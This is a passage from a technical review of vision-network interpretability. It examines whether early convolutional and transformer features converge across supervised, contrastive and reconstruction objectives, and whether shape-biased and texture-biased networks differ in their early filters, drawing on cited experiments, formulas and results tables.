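Researchers could test whether adversarial training makes early features converge by training standard and robust versions of a ResNet, a VGG and a ViT on the same photographs, with several seeds for each. They would then compare tuning curves for gratings and arcs at several scales, using layers with similar receptive fields.

If robust networks resemble one another only because they lose the same details, their coarse edge and curve detectors should be no more alike across architectures than those of standard networks. Blurring the photographs should also make standard networks look about as similar to one another as robust ones do. If adversarial training does more than remove details, the coarse detectors should match better in robust networks, for example in their range of orientations or tuning width, and standard networks should still look less similar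 to one another after blurring.

Standard networks trained from the start on blurred photographs would be a further control. If their early features resembled one another as much as those of robust networks do, the cause would be the missing detail rather than adversarial training. Repeating the test with TRADES and MART would show whether any shared features appear in robust networks in general or only in those trained by one method.

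## Early features under supervised and self-supervised training

In self-supervised training, a network learns from images without labels. If early features depend mainly on the images and the learning algorithm, they should be similar with or without labels. A more specific hypothesis is that a training objective changes early features when it changes the input or which information is worth keeping, and otherwise mainly changes later layers. Most of the evidence fits this hypothesis, but training on hidden patches is harder to reconcile with it, because it seems to alter how vision transformers use attention from the first layers on.

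### What each objective rewards

Contrastive training rewards a network for recognising that two altered pictures come from the same photograph. SimCLR, a well-known version, takes a batch of N photographs and makes two views of each by cropping it at random, changing its colours and so on. The network turns each view into a list of numbers v. For two views i and j of one photograph, the loss is

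loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(v_i, v_j) / τ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(sim(v_i, v_k) / τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. With two photographs there are four views. If τ = 0.5, the matching view has a similarity of 0.9 and the other two have 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If the match is no more similar than the others, the loss is 1.10.

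The loss falls when the network discards what differs between views and keeps what distinguishes one photograph from another. Changing the colours makes exact colour an unreliable cue. MoCo works in a similar way. DINO trains one copy of a network to predict another copy's output for a different view. It does not contrast photographs, but researchers usually group it with the contrastive methods.

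Reconstruction methods reward detail. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image's patches and learns to fill them in, with a loss of

loss = average over hidden patches of ‖predicted pixels − true pixels‖²

A slightly wrong shade of green raises this loss even if it makes no difference to what the picture shows.

Older self-supervised methods trained networks on invented tasks. A colourisation network receives a greyscale photograph and predicts its colours. RotNet receives a photograph rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees and predicts the rotation. These tasks reward a network only for extracting information that helps to solve them, and colourisation also removes colour from the input.

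### SimCLR and labels in the same architecture

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, three with SimCLR and three with labels, and compared them by CKA. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add something to a running total:

h_(l+1) = h_l + r_l

Here h_l is the total that enters block l, and r_l is what the block adds. In the very early layers, r_l was similar in the two kinds of network. Grigg and colleagues suggest that both may have learned Gabor filters, though they did not examine the filters. In later blocks r_l was quite different, but h_l stayed similar until the last group of blocks, where it rapidly diverged.

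It may seem odd that networks can add different things and still have similar totals. Suppose two networks start with identical activity of variance 1 in every direction, and one block in each then adds unrelated activity of variance v. The CKA between their totals is

CKA = 1 / (1 + v)²

If one block adds variance v = 0.1, CKA is still 0.83. But after ten such blocks the added variance is 1, and CKA is only 0.25. If the real totals stayed similar through many blocks, the additions were probably either very small or related to each other. The two networks might, for instance, add much the same information in different blocks. The SimCLR results support this explanation, because when those networks entered a new group of blocks, they kept resembling earlier supervised layers for a while and then caught up.

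The last layers reflect the two objectives directly. Grigg and colleagues made two randomly altered copies of every test image and compared a network's responses to the two sets of copies. In the SimCLR networks, the responses became more alike with depth, especially near the end. In the supervised networks, they became less alike until the last group of blocks, where grouping by class increased sharply. The alterations were milder for the supervised networks, so only the trends are comparable.

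### Why CKA and stitching disagree

Bansal and colleagues made a similar comparison with ResNet-18s, and their two measures gave different results. CKA between the SimCLR and supervised networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, and the two differed more than a pair of supervised networks with different seeds. But stitching them together lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, whichever network supplied the lower layers. Stitching two networks that differed only in seed lowered it by about the same amount. On ImageNet, the drop was at most about five points for ResNet-50s trained with SimCLR, DINO and SwAV, a clustering-based method.

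Both answers can be right because CKA counts all the activity in a layer, whereas stitching counts only what helps to classify images. Suppose the two networks share ten uncorrelated units of variance 1, and the SimCLR network has one more unit, unrelated to the rest, with variance 5. Then

CKA = 10 / √(10 × (10 + 25)) = 0.53

The stitching penalty is still zero. Such units would help with SimCLR's training objective, which, unlike classification, requires distinguishing between two photographs of similar frogs, perhaps by their backgrounds.

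Stitching shows that SimCLR learns what a classifier needs, in a form that a simple connector can pass on. But stitching would miss early detectors that SimCLR learns and classification doesn't use. It is also weak evidence about the first few layers, as is CKA. Bansal and colleagues found that CKA, too, rates untrained early layers as similar to trained ones.

Another experiment kept the labels but reduced them to two classes, animals and objects such as ships and trucks. Roughly the first half of the resulting network's layers worked about as well in a standard ten-class network as that network's own layers. So the first half of a network can be useful for distinctions that its training never required.

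### Filters from a single photograph

Networks need very few images to learn early filters. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) replaced ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with altered copies of a single picture. They cropped regions as small as a thousandth of the picture's area, rotated them by up to 35 degrees, flipped some and changed their colours. They then trained AlexNets with three methods: RotNet, BiGAN (which trains alongside a network that generates images) and DeepCluster (which sorts images into clusters and learns to predict the cluster).

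To test each layer, Asano and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on that layer's output to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 1.28 million images | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 50.5 |
| DeepCluster, 1.28 million images | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 30.6 |
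| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| RotNet, one photograph | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 21.9 |
| BiGAN, one photograph | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 16.0 |
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 14.1 |

First-layer filters trained on one photograph did at least as well as those trained on a million labelled ones. They included the usual Gabor-like edge detectors and colour blobs. This agrees with the two 1996 studies that derived edge filters from a handful of photographs. A large photograph contains many different small patches, and each first-layer filter covers only a small patch at a time.

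The alterations were essential. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a network trained on identical copies of one picture scored 57.9% in the first layer, compared with 57.8% for random weights. Varying the size of the crops raised the trained network's score to 67.9%, slightly above the 66.5% for a network trained with labels.

Asano and colleagues conclude that one image can teach the first few layers as well as millions of images and manual labels can. This is true of the first layer but overstated for the second, where features learned with labels scored about five points higher. When they froze the first two layers of the best single-photograph network and trained the remaining layers with labels, accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 59.4% for an AlexNet trained normally.

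Accuracy fell to 42.6% with two frozen layers of random weights, a far larger loss than Chowers and Weiss found with one such layer in deep VGG networks. Freezing two layers instead of one explains some of the difference, but the size of the loss suggests that random filters are a poor substitute for learned ones when the filters are as wide as AlexNet's.

BiGAN and DeepCluster were trained on the same photograph with the same architecture, but BiGAN's first layer had many edge detectors, while DeepCluster's seemed to have many somewhat redundant point detectors. A linear classifier performed about equally well on either first layer. This is evidence that the mix of early filters depends partly on the objective, and that different mixes can give similar accuracy. However, the comparison relies on looking at pictures of the filters, and counting each type over several seeds would be more convincing.

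### Colour detectors and grey photographs

The clearest case of a feature failing to recur under self-supervision involves colour. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) labelled the units of twelve self-supervised networks, almost all of them AlexNets. Most of the networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The colourisation network, which was trained on greyscale photographs, had almost no colour detectors.

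Zhou and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. That is an awkward explanation here, since the task was to predict colour. The input explains the result better. In a grey photograph the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal, so a first-layer filter computes

a(x, y) = Σ_(i,j) [ w(i, j, red) + w(i, j, green) + w(i, j, blue) ] · L(x + i, y + j) + b

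where L is the brightness. Only the sum of the three weights matters. No training could turn such a filter into a detector for yellow beside blue, because it would respond in the same way to grey pictures of a lemon on a plate whatever their original colours.

Zhou and colleagues examined the fifth and last convolutional layer, so their measurements provide little evidence about early vision. Colour detectors are scarce in that layer even in ordinary networks. In an AlexNet trained with labels, people could interpret 57 of the 96 units in the first layer, and 36 of those detected colours. In the fifth layer they could interpret 194 units, but only 12 of those detected colours. The absence of colour in grey input is therefore stronger evidence about the first layer than the unit counts are.

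Colour contrast detectors are among the best-documented early features, so their absence is an exception to the weakest universality claim. But a network trained with labels on greyscale photographs would also lack them, so self-supervision is not the cause.

Making colour unreliable during training affects early features much less than removing it. According to *Growing to See* (2026), the standard recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet randomly shifts colours, turns some views grey, blurs some and inverts bright pixels in others. A network that relied heavily on colour would often fail to match such views. DINOv2 is trained similarly, yet it has early features that detect colours, apparently because enough coloured views remain to make detecting colour useful.

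### Attention in transformers trained six ways

A ViT's early layers are freer than a CNN's to work locally or globally, so the training objective might affect them more. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023) compared six ViTs with the same architecture: one trained with labels, three trained as CLIP, DINO and MoCo, and two trained to predict hidden patches, MAE and BEiT. They measured each attention head's average attention distance, as Raghu and colleagues had done.

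In all six models, many heads in the first layers attended to distant patches, and attention distances then fell around layers three to six. After that, distances rose again in the models trained with labels, captions or contrastive methods, while MAE and BEiT kept a mixture of local and global heads to the end. Walmer and colleagues conclude that the order in which a ViT processes local and global information depends on its training method. This is true of the network as a whole, but most of the difference is in the middle and late layers.

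Walmer and colleagues also found, in all six models, a kind of attention head that earlier work had not highlighted. It attends to a patch at a fixed offset from the current one, such as the patch directly above. They argue that ViTs need these heads because attention, unlike convolution, has no built-in way to check that one feature lies in a particular direction from another. A detector for a curve that crosses several patches would need this check. The presence of these heads under every training objective is a good reason to test whether ViTs use them for curves, which nobody seems to have done.

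### Hidden patches and the early layers

Average attention distance is a coarse measure, since two heads with the same average can attend to different things. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes et al., 2023) used CKA to compare ViTs trained on ImageNet with MoCo, DINO and MAE, and its results are the best evidence that the training objective can alter early processing.

MoCo and DINO had very similar early and middle layers and differed mainly in the last three of their twelve blocks, much as the hypothesis predicts. MAE differed greatly from both, starting in the early layers. Part of this difference arose because the first quarter of MAE's layers corresponded to the first half of the layers in MoCo and DINO, so layers with the same number were at different stages of processing.

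But pace is only part of the explanation. Shekhar and colleagues compared MoCo and MAE by layer type and found that the fully connected layers, which process each patch separately, were much more alike than the attention and normalisation layers. MoCo's first and middle attention layers did not resemble MAE's at any depth. Both objectives may lead a ViT to detect similar things within a patch but combine patches differently, though CKA alone can't confirm this.

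The objective sometimes mattered more than the architecture. A CNN and a ViT both trained to match views were more alike than two ViTs, one trained to match views and the other to reconstruct patches. This comparison covers all depths together, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of early vision. Still, it suggests that a survey of CNNs and ViTs trained with the same objective could overestimate how universal features are.

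*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reached a related conclusion by comparing MoCo, a contrastive method, with SimMIM, another method that reconstructs hidden patches. The study found that the early layers matter most in reconstruction and the later layers in contrastive training. In SimMIM, attention changed each patch differently and increased the differences between patches. In MoCo's later layers, attention changed all the patches of an image in nearly the same way. This made whole images easier to tell apart but reduced the differences between patches within each image.

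Park and colleagues also found that SimMIM relies more on high spatial frequencies and MoCo on low ones, which they connect with a bias towards texture in SimMIM and shape in MoCo. Their Fourier analysis measured how activity varies across the grid of patches, not fine stripes within a 16-pixel-wide patch, so it doesn't show whether SimMIM has finer Gabor filters. They also found that high-frequency noise in the images reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo's, which is more direct evidence that reconstruction preserves fine detail somewhere in the network.

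### Concepts in four pretrained transformers

Labelling the units is a way to compare their content instead of their geometry. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, each with twelve blocks and 768 units per block. An automatic method labelled each unit with one of 20,000 common English words, based on the images that excited it most. The researchers kept only the labels that fitted better than average, which left a little over 300 units per layer.

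Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four models. In the supervised ViT, 19 first-layer units had the label "green". Differences due to training were clearer in later layers. Almost half of MAE's labelled units in the middle layers were for textures and materials, more than in the other models. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter were for activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. In a ResNet-50, colours also appeared in the earliest layers, followed by textures and then objects.

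This supports the weakest universality claim across objectives, but word labels describe early vision features only coarsely. The vocabulary has no separate names for an edge at 30 degrees and one at 60. The method also works from whole images, and early ViT features often respond to only a few patches, so a line detector could easily be labelled with the dominant colour of the images that activate it most. Researchers labelled the SAE features of DINOv2 and CLIP from the patches themselves and found lines as well as colours. Colour may therefore be less dominant in the first layer than Dorszewski and colleagues found.

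The four models also learned from different images. The supervised ViT was trained on ImageNet-21k, DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images, and CLIP on captioned images from the internet. The similarity of their early features is more impressive given this variety, but the differences in later layers could come from the images as much as from the objectives.

### Low-level information from first layer to last

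Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, asked which images a layer places close together. They compared a supervised ViT, a supervised CNN called ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel. Their measure for two layers A and B is

imbalance(A → B) ≈ (2 / N) · average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A

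where N is the number of images. If the nearest neighbours in A are also the nearest in B, the imbalance is close to 0. If they are in random positions, their average rank is about N/2 and the imbalance is 1. The measure has a direction, so it can reveal that one layer contains information the other lacks. Early layers generally resembled early layers in the other models, and late layers resembled late ones. iGPT was the exception, because all its layers looked most like the early layers of the rest.

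Mahaut and Baroni then sorted images by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these low-level categories with it, compared with 15.2% by chance. The share dropped in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. A classifier can discard details such as background colour once it has recognised the object, whereas DINOv2 uses both. In these models, the objective therefore determines how deep into the network low-level information is kept, rather than whether it is extracted.

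The early agreement may not reflect shared orientation detectors, because a layer could group images by edge density, a property of the whole photograph, without having detectors for any particular orientation. Mahaut and Baroni report no results for an untrained network on this test, and one would probably beat chance too.

iGPT does differ early on. Its second layer depends much less on edges and texture than the other models' second layers do, and more on colour. The next-pixel objective may be responsible, since the colours nearby are a good guide to the next pixel. But iGPT also takes in an image one pixel at a time, and a single pixel has a colour but no edge. It must use attention to detect even the smallest edge, whereas a ViT's first step already covers a whole patch. In that case the form of the input would be the cause.

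Evidence on DINOv3 suggests the same, but little of it concerns early features specifically. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested every layer of supervised ViTs, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on pairs of images. In all four, the early and middle layers represented realistic scenes well. Most of the models lost this information towards the last layers, but DINOv3 did not. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that classification accuracy rises steadily with depth, while distance estimation and object tracking work best around layer 32, somewhat before the last layer. *ViT-Split* (2025) finds that DINOv2 models of different sizes are more alike in their early layers than in their later ones. Later layers evidently vary more than early ones even when models share a training objective.

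### Input, information and the hypothesis

The claim about input is the most secure part of the hypothesis, since a filter can't detect a colour that its input never contains. Fair evidence also supports the idea that most changes of training objective affect later layers. SimCLR and supervised ResNets diverge in their final layers, as do MoCo and DINO, and the attention distances in Walmer and colleagues' six models separate from the middle layers onwards. However, almost all this evidence compares whole layers rather than individual features.

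The part of the explanation about which information is worth keeping is harder to test, because it can account for almost any result after the fact. If MAE's early layers differ from MoCo's, one can say that MAE's objective requires different information, but if they had turned out the same, one could say that both objectives require edges.

The training method MSN hides image patches, as MAE does, but trains the network to match views, as MoCo and DINO do. Shekhar and colleagues found that MSN resembled the other view-matching models more than it resembled MAE. Hiding patches therefore isn't enough to produce MAE's unusual layers, which more likely result from having to reconstruct the patches.

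Chowers and Weiss's account of first-layer filters assumes that a small patch carries almost no information about the training target. Reconstruction breaks that assumption, because a patch carries a lot of information about the pixels next to it. MAE's patch embedding should therefore have a different energy profile from that of a supervised ViT trained on the same photographs, probably with more energy in the components that best predict neighbouring patches. If the two profiles matched as closely as those of two runs that differ only in their random seed, MAE's early differences would have to begin with attention.

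## Whether texture-biased and shape-biased networks have different early features

Researchers calculate shape bias from a network's final answers, so a difference in bias could arise in any layer. A texture-biased network might lack early detectors for lines and curves, or it might have the same early detectors as a shape-biased network but give those for lines and curves less weight in later layers. Only the first possibility would count against the universality of early features. Most of the evidence favours the second, although training on pictures without colour or texture does change the first layer.

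A simplified classifier shows how little might need to change. Suppose its last layer receives evidence s for the shape's class and t for the texture's class, and it chooses the shape when

w_s · s > w_t · t

If the shape evidence s and the texture evidence t are equal in every cue-conflict image, a network that weights shape by 0.49 and texture by 0.51 has a shape bias of 0%. Swapping the weights raises the bias to 100%. The evidence varies in real images, so the bias would change more gradually, but a modest difference in the later weights could still produce a large difference in bias.

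### Changing the bias of one architecture

To make Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted each photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur might keep its long tail but lose its fur. They made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one method.

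Small patches of texture reveal much less about the class in stylised pictures than in ordinary photographs. This was tested with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose units can respond only to small regions of the image. With regions nine pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised pictures. An unrestricted ResNet-50 fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

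Features learned from stylised pictures also worked fairly well on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on photographs reached 16.4% on stylised pictures.

Much simpler changes to the training images also raise shape bias. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) distorted the colours of ImageNet photographs, blurred them, added noise and used larger crops. Standard training can crop a photograph to as little as 8% of its area, which often cuts off an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur. With all these changes and longer training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

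| How ResNet-50 was trained | Shape bias (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels, matching altered copies (Exemplar) | 14.4 | Hermann and colleagues |
| With labels, standard method | 22.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Without labels, predicting rotation | 32.3 | Hermann and colleagues |
| Without labels, SimCLR | 37.0 | Hermann and colleagues |
| With labels and SimCLR's image alterations | 40.4 | Hermann and colleagues |
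| With labels, larger crops, colour distortion, blur and noise | 62.2 | Hermann and colleagues |
| With labels, adversarial training | 70.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| With labels, Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4 | Chen and colleagues |

The architecture is essentially the same throughout the table, so the bias depends heavily on training. SimCLR's image augmentations seem to matter more than its lack of labels, because a supervised network trained with the same augmentations had a slightly higher shape bias. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with local attention made little difference (20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matched CNN).

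Self-supervised CNNs were mostly texture-biased in 2020. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight of them with 24 supervised CNNs. The three SimCLR networks were the least texture-biased of the eight, but they still followed texture in 58.3 to 61.2% of their correct answers, about as often as a supervised Inception-V3. Supervised and self-supervised networks also tended to make mistakes on the same images, with as much overlap between the two groups as within each.

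### Objections to the cue-conflict test

The contrast with people may be exaggerated, because the textures in the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. Hermann and colleagues looked at earlier data and found that people encouraged to go by texture named it correctly only 14.2% of the time, when guessing would give 6.25%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which people agreed much less about the textures (0.29) than about the shapes (0.73), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

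Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may not be due to texture. It also fills the background with texture, so the texture's class takes up more of the image than the shape's class. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

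Kim and colleagues also object to the score. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture right in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gets the shape right in 80% and the texture right in 20%. The score can therefore rise because a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes.

The usual scoring also considers only the test's own categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not one of them, the test may count its second choice, "cat". With this restriction, the ImageNet CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%. With all labels allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Shape bias calculated from these averages would be 40% with the restriction and 16% without it, so this flaw makes CNNs look less texture-biased.

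### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is mostly missing, rather than putting cues in conflict. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. Cutting the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges reduces texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removes colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

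| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. When shuffling disrupted local shape but preserved nearly all the texture, the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, so texture alone is evidently not enough for it to classify images well.

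However, the comparison between cues is uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Removing more of the texture might have reduced the network's accuracy much more. Comparisons between networks on the same cue are more reliable, and they suggest that modern training matters more than the choice between a CNN and a ViT, since the modern ResNet-50 and the ViT have similar profiles.

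The test is also weak evidence about the first layer. A 6 × 6 grid divides a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide. ResNet-50's first filters are 7 pixels wide, so about 70% of their possible positions ((31/37)²) lie entirely within one piece. Shuffling the pieces therefore moves most first-layer responses without changing the patterns that cause them. The lost accuracy must come largely from later layers, which depend on how those patterns fit together, and partly from the false edges where pieces meet.

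Kim and colleagues built another alternative, REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. Its 6,000 pictures come from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each cue, the score is

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

where r_i is the rank that the network gives the correct label of image i among all its labels. A correct first choice counts as 1 and a correct second choice as 1/2. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

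A ResNet-50 with basic training had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This is further evidence that the texture bias of CNNs depends on the test. But the exact preference also depends on which classes are chosen, because the shape and texture pictures show different objects. Easier shape classes would make every network look more shape-biased.

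Among newer models, the self-supervised DINOv2 models all preferred shape on both REFINED-BIAS and the cue-conflict images. The three OpenCLIP models all preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one did so significantly on the cue-conflict images. Contrastive ResNet-50s preferred shape more than the supervised baseline on REFINED-BIAS but not on the cue-conflict images. Training without labels therefore does not always produce the texture bias that most self-supervised CNNs had in 2020.

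The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training, which sharply increases shape preference on the cue-conflict images but has no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues count the null result in their test's favour because they expected it, but that is a weak reason. Chen and colleagues had earlier found signs of greater reliance on shape without using conflicting cues. They used photographs that both a standard and a robust ResNet-50 classified correctly. When the pieces of each photograph were rearranged, the robust network recognised 34% of them and the standard one 58%. On silhouettes, the robust network recognised 22% and the standard one 4%. It therefore seems premature to conclude that adversarial training leaves the use of shape unchanged.

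### First-layer filters of a network trained on edges

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) reported the clearest difference in early features in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* They converted photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into black-and-white edge maps and trained a ResNet-18 on them. They froze its first convolutional layer and continued training on a mixture of edge maps and photographs. The first-layer filters were colourless and looked much more like Gabor filters than those of networks trained on photographs or stylised pictures.

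The filters lack colour because edge maps, like greyscale photographs, have none, and the first layer was frozen before the network received colour photographs. The sharper Gabor filters are more interesting because they suggest that training on contours alone affects the form of edge detectors as well as their colour. But this comparison relies on looking at pictures of the filters.

These colourless filters may contribute to the shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues observed a stronger bias towards global shape when they froze the first convolutional layer and the normalisation settings after it than when they let every layer change. However, a network does not need such filters to classify by shape. On 400 cue-conflict images, a network trained on photographs chose the shape's class 63 times and the edge-trained network chose it 155 times. A network trained on stylised pictures chose it 144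 times, even though it had no colourless filters.

### Spatial frequency and shape bias

A first layer could also affect shape bias through the spatial frequencies it passes on. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks use to recognise objects. They converted photographs to low-contrast greyscale and added noise in one frequency band at a time. If a little noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer probably relies on that band.

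For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. With frequency measured in octaves, or doublings, the width of the curve is

bandwidth = 2σ · √(ln 4)

where σ is the standard deviation of the fitted curve. People had a bandwidth of one octave. The networks ranged from 2.3 octaves for a ViT to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

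Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and adding centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. That is surprisingly high for three such simple properties, given how complicated shape is.

The experiment is weak evidence about early units because it measured only the networks' answers. Two networks could have identical Gabor filters, but noise at some frequencies might affect only one of them because its later layers rely more on the filters for those frequencies. Differences in architecture and training data could also affect both the band of frequencies where noise disrupts a network and its bias toward texture or shape.

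Adversarial training gives another reason to doubt that a narrow band causes shape bias. Subramanian and colleagues found that it widens the band. If the general trend held, this would go with a weaker shape bias, but the robust ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues tested had a shape bias of about 70%. Robust networks also have smoother first-layer filters, but this does not resolve the conflict, because the band describes a network's behaviour rather than its weights.

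### Where the bias appears inside a network

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, compared the inside of texture-biased and shape-biased ResNet-50s directly. They repainted photographs with five textures and then made two kinds of image pair. One kind showed the same photograph in two textures, so its members shared only shape. The other showed different objects in the same texture. For each unit, they calculated how strongly its responses to the two members of a pair were correlated:

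ρ = Cov(z_a, z_b) / √(Var(z_a) · Var(z_b))

Here z_a and z_b are the unit's responses to the two images. If ρ is high for pairs that share a shape, the unit contains information about shape. Islam and colleagues summed the correlations in each layer to estimate the shares of units for shape, texture and everything else. The table gives the percentage for shape at the end of each of ResNet-50's five stages.

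| Stage | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on both, then ImageNet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 26.2 | 18.4 |

The networks hardly differ until the fourth stage. The texture shares follow the same pattern, at 42.2% in the first stage of all three networks but 33.8% and 23.3% in the last stage of the first two. This is consistent with the networks having similar early features and combining them differently later.

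The third network studied by Islam and colleagues suggests that even a difference in the fourth stage need not determine whether a network relies on texture or shape. Its fourth stage matches that of the network trained on stylised pictures, but its fifth is much closer to the ordinary network's. Chen and colleagues found a texture bias of 79.7% in a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. If the third network behaved similarly, its last stage largely determined which cue it used.

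The first stage has 64 units, so the 12.5% on which the networks agree is exactly eight units, and rounding to whole units would hide small differences. More importantly, these percentages estimate how much information about shape a layer carries, and they do not identify its features. A layer of broad edge detectors and a layer of fine ones could have the same total. Islam and colleagues therefore show that the early balance between shape and texture is stable, but not that the early features are the same.

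### Changing the answers without changing the filters

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues tests the role of later use more directly. They took the network trained on photographs, fixed all its filters and retrained only the settings of its normalisation layers on stylised pictures. For each channel, these layers compute

output = γ · (x − μ) / s + β

where μ and s are the mean and spread of the activity, γ is an adjustable strength and β an adjustable offset. Changing γ and β can make a channel count for more or less without changing the filter that produced it.

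Changing only the normalisation settings raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. That is more than four fifths of the gain from training all the weights with stylised pictures, which had produced 144 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary CNNs do learn shape features but give them little weight.

This is the most convincing evidence that bias can change while filters stay the same. It doesn't show that only the last layers matter, because the network has normalisation layers throughout. A new offset in an early layer changes which inputs make a unit active after the ReLU, so the early features may have become more or less selective while keeping their patterns.

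Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by decoding information that the networks underuse. They froze two texture-biased networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained linear classifiers on the activity of single layers to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. With chance at 6.25%, accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. For ResNet-50, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

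Shape was easier to decode than texture in every convolutional layer of AlexNet, and became harder to decode only in the later fully connected layers. So AlexNet's texture bias does not come from a failure to extract shape early. The comparison favours shape somewhat, because the test images include ten examples of each shape but only three of each texture. Decoding, like stitching, is also weak evidence that a network has specific early detectors.

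### Removing one channel at a time

Chen and colleagues found that channels Network Dissection had labelled as texture detectors affected both shape and texture answers, which suggests that the two don't depend on separate detectors. They set each channel of a standard and a robust AlexNet to zero, one at a time, and counted how many correct shape and texture answers changed. One channel labelled "spiralled" also responded to clocks and car wheels, and removing it changed 18 shape answers and 22 texture answers.

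One reason may be that a curved stripe can be part of a repeating pattern or an outline, and the same early unit can respond to both. Robust networks tend to classify the cue-conflict images by shape, even though they have more texture detectors than standard networks.

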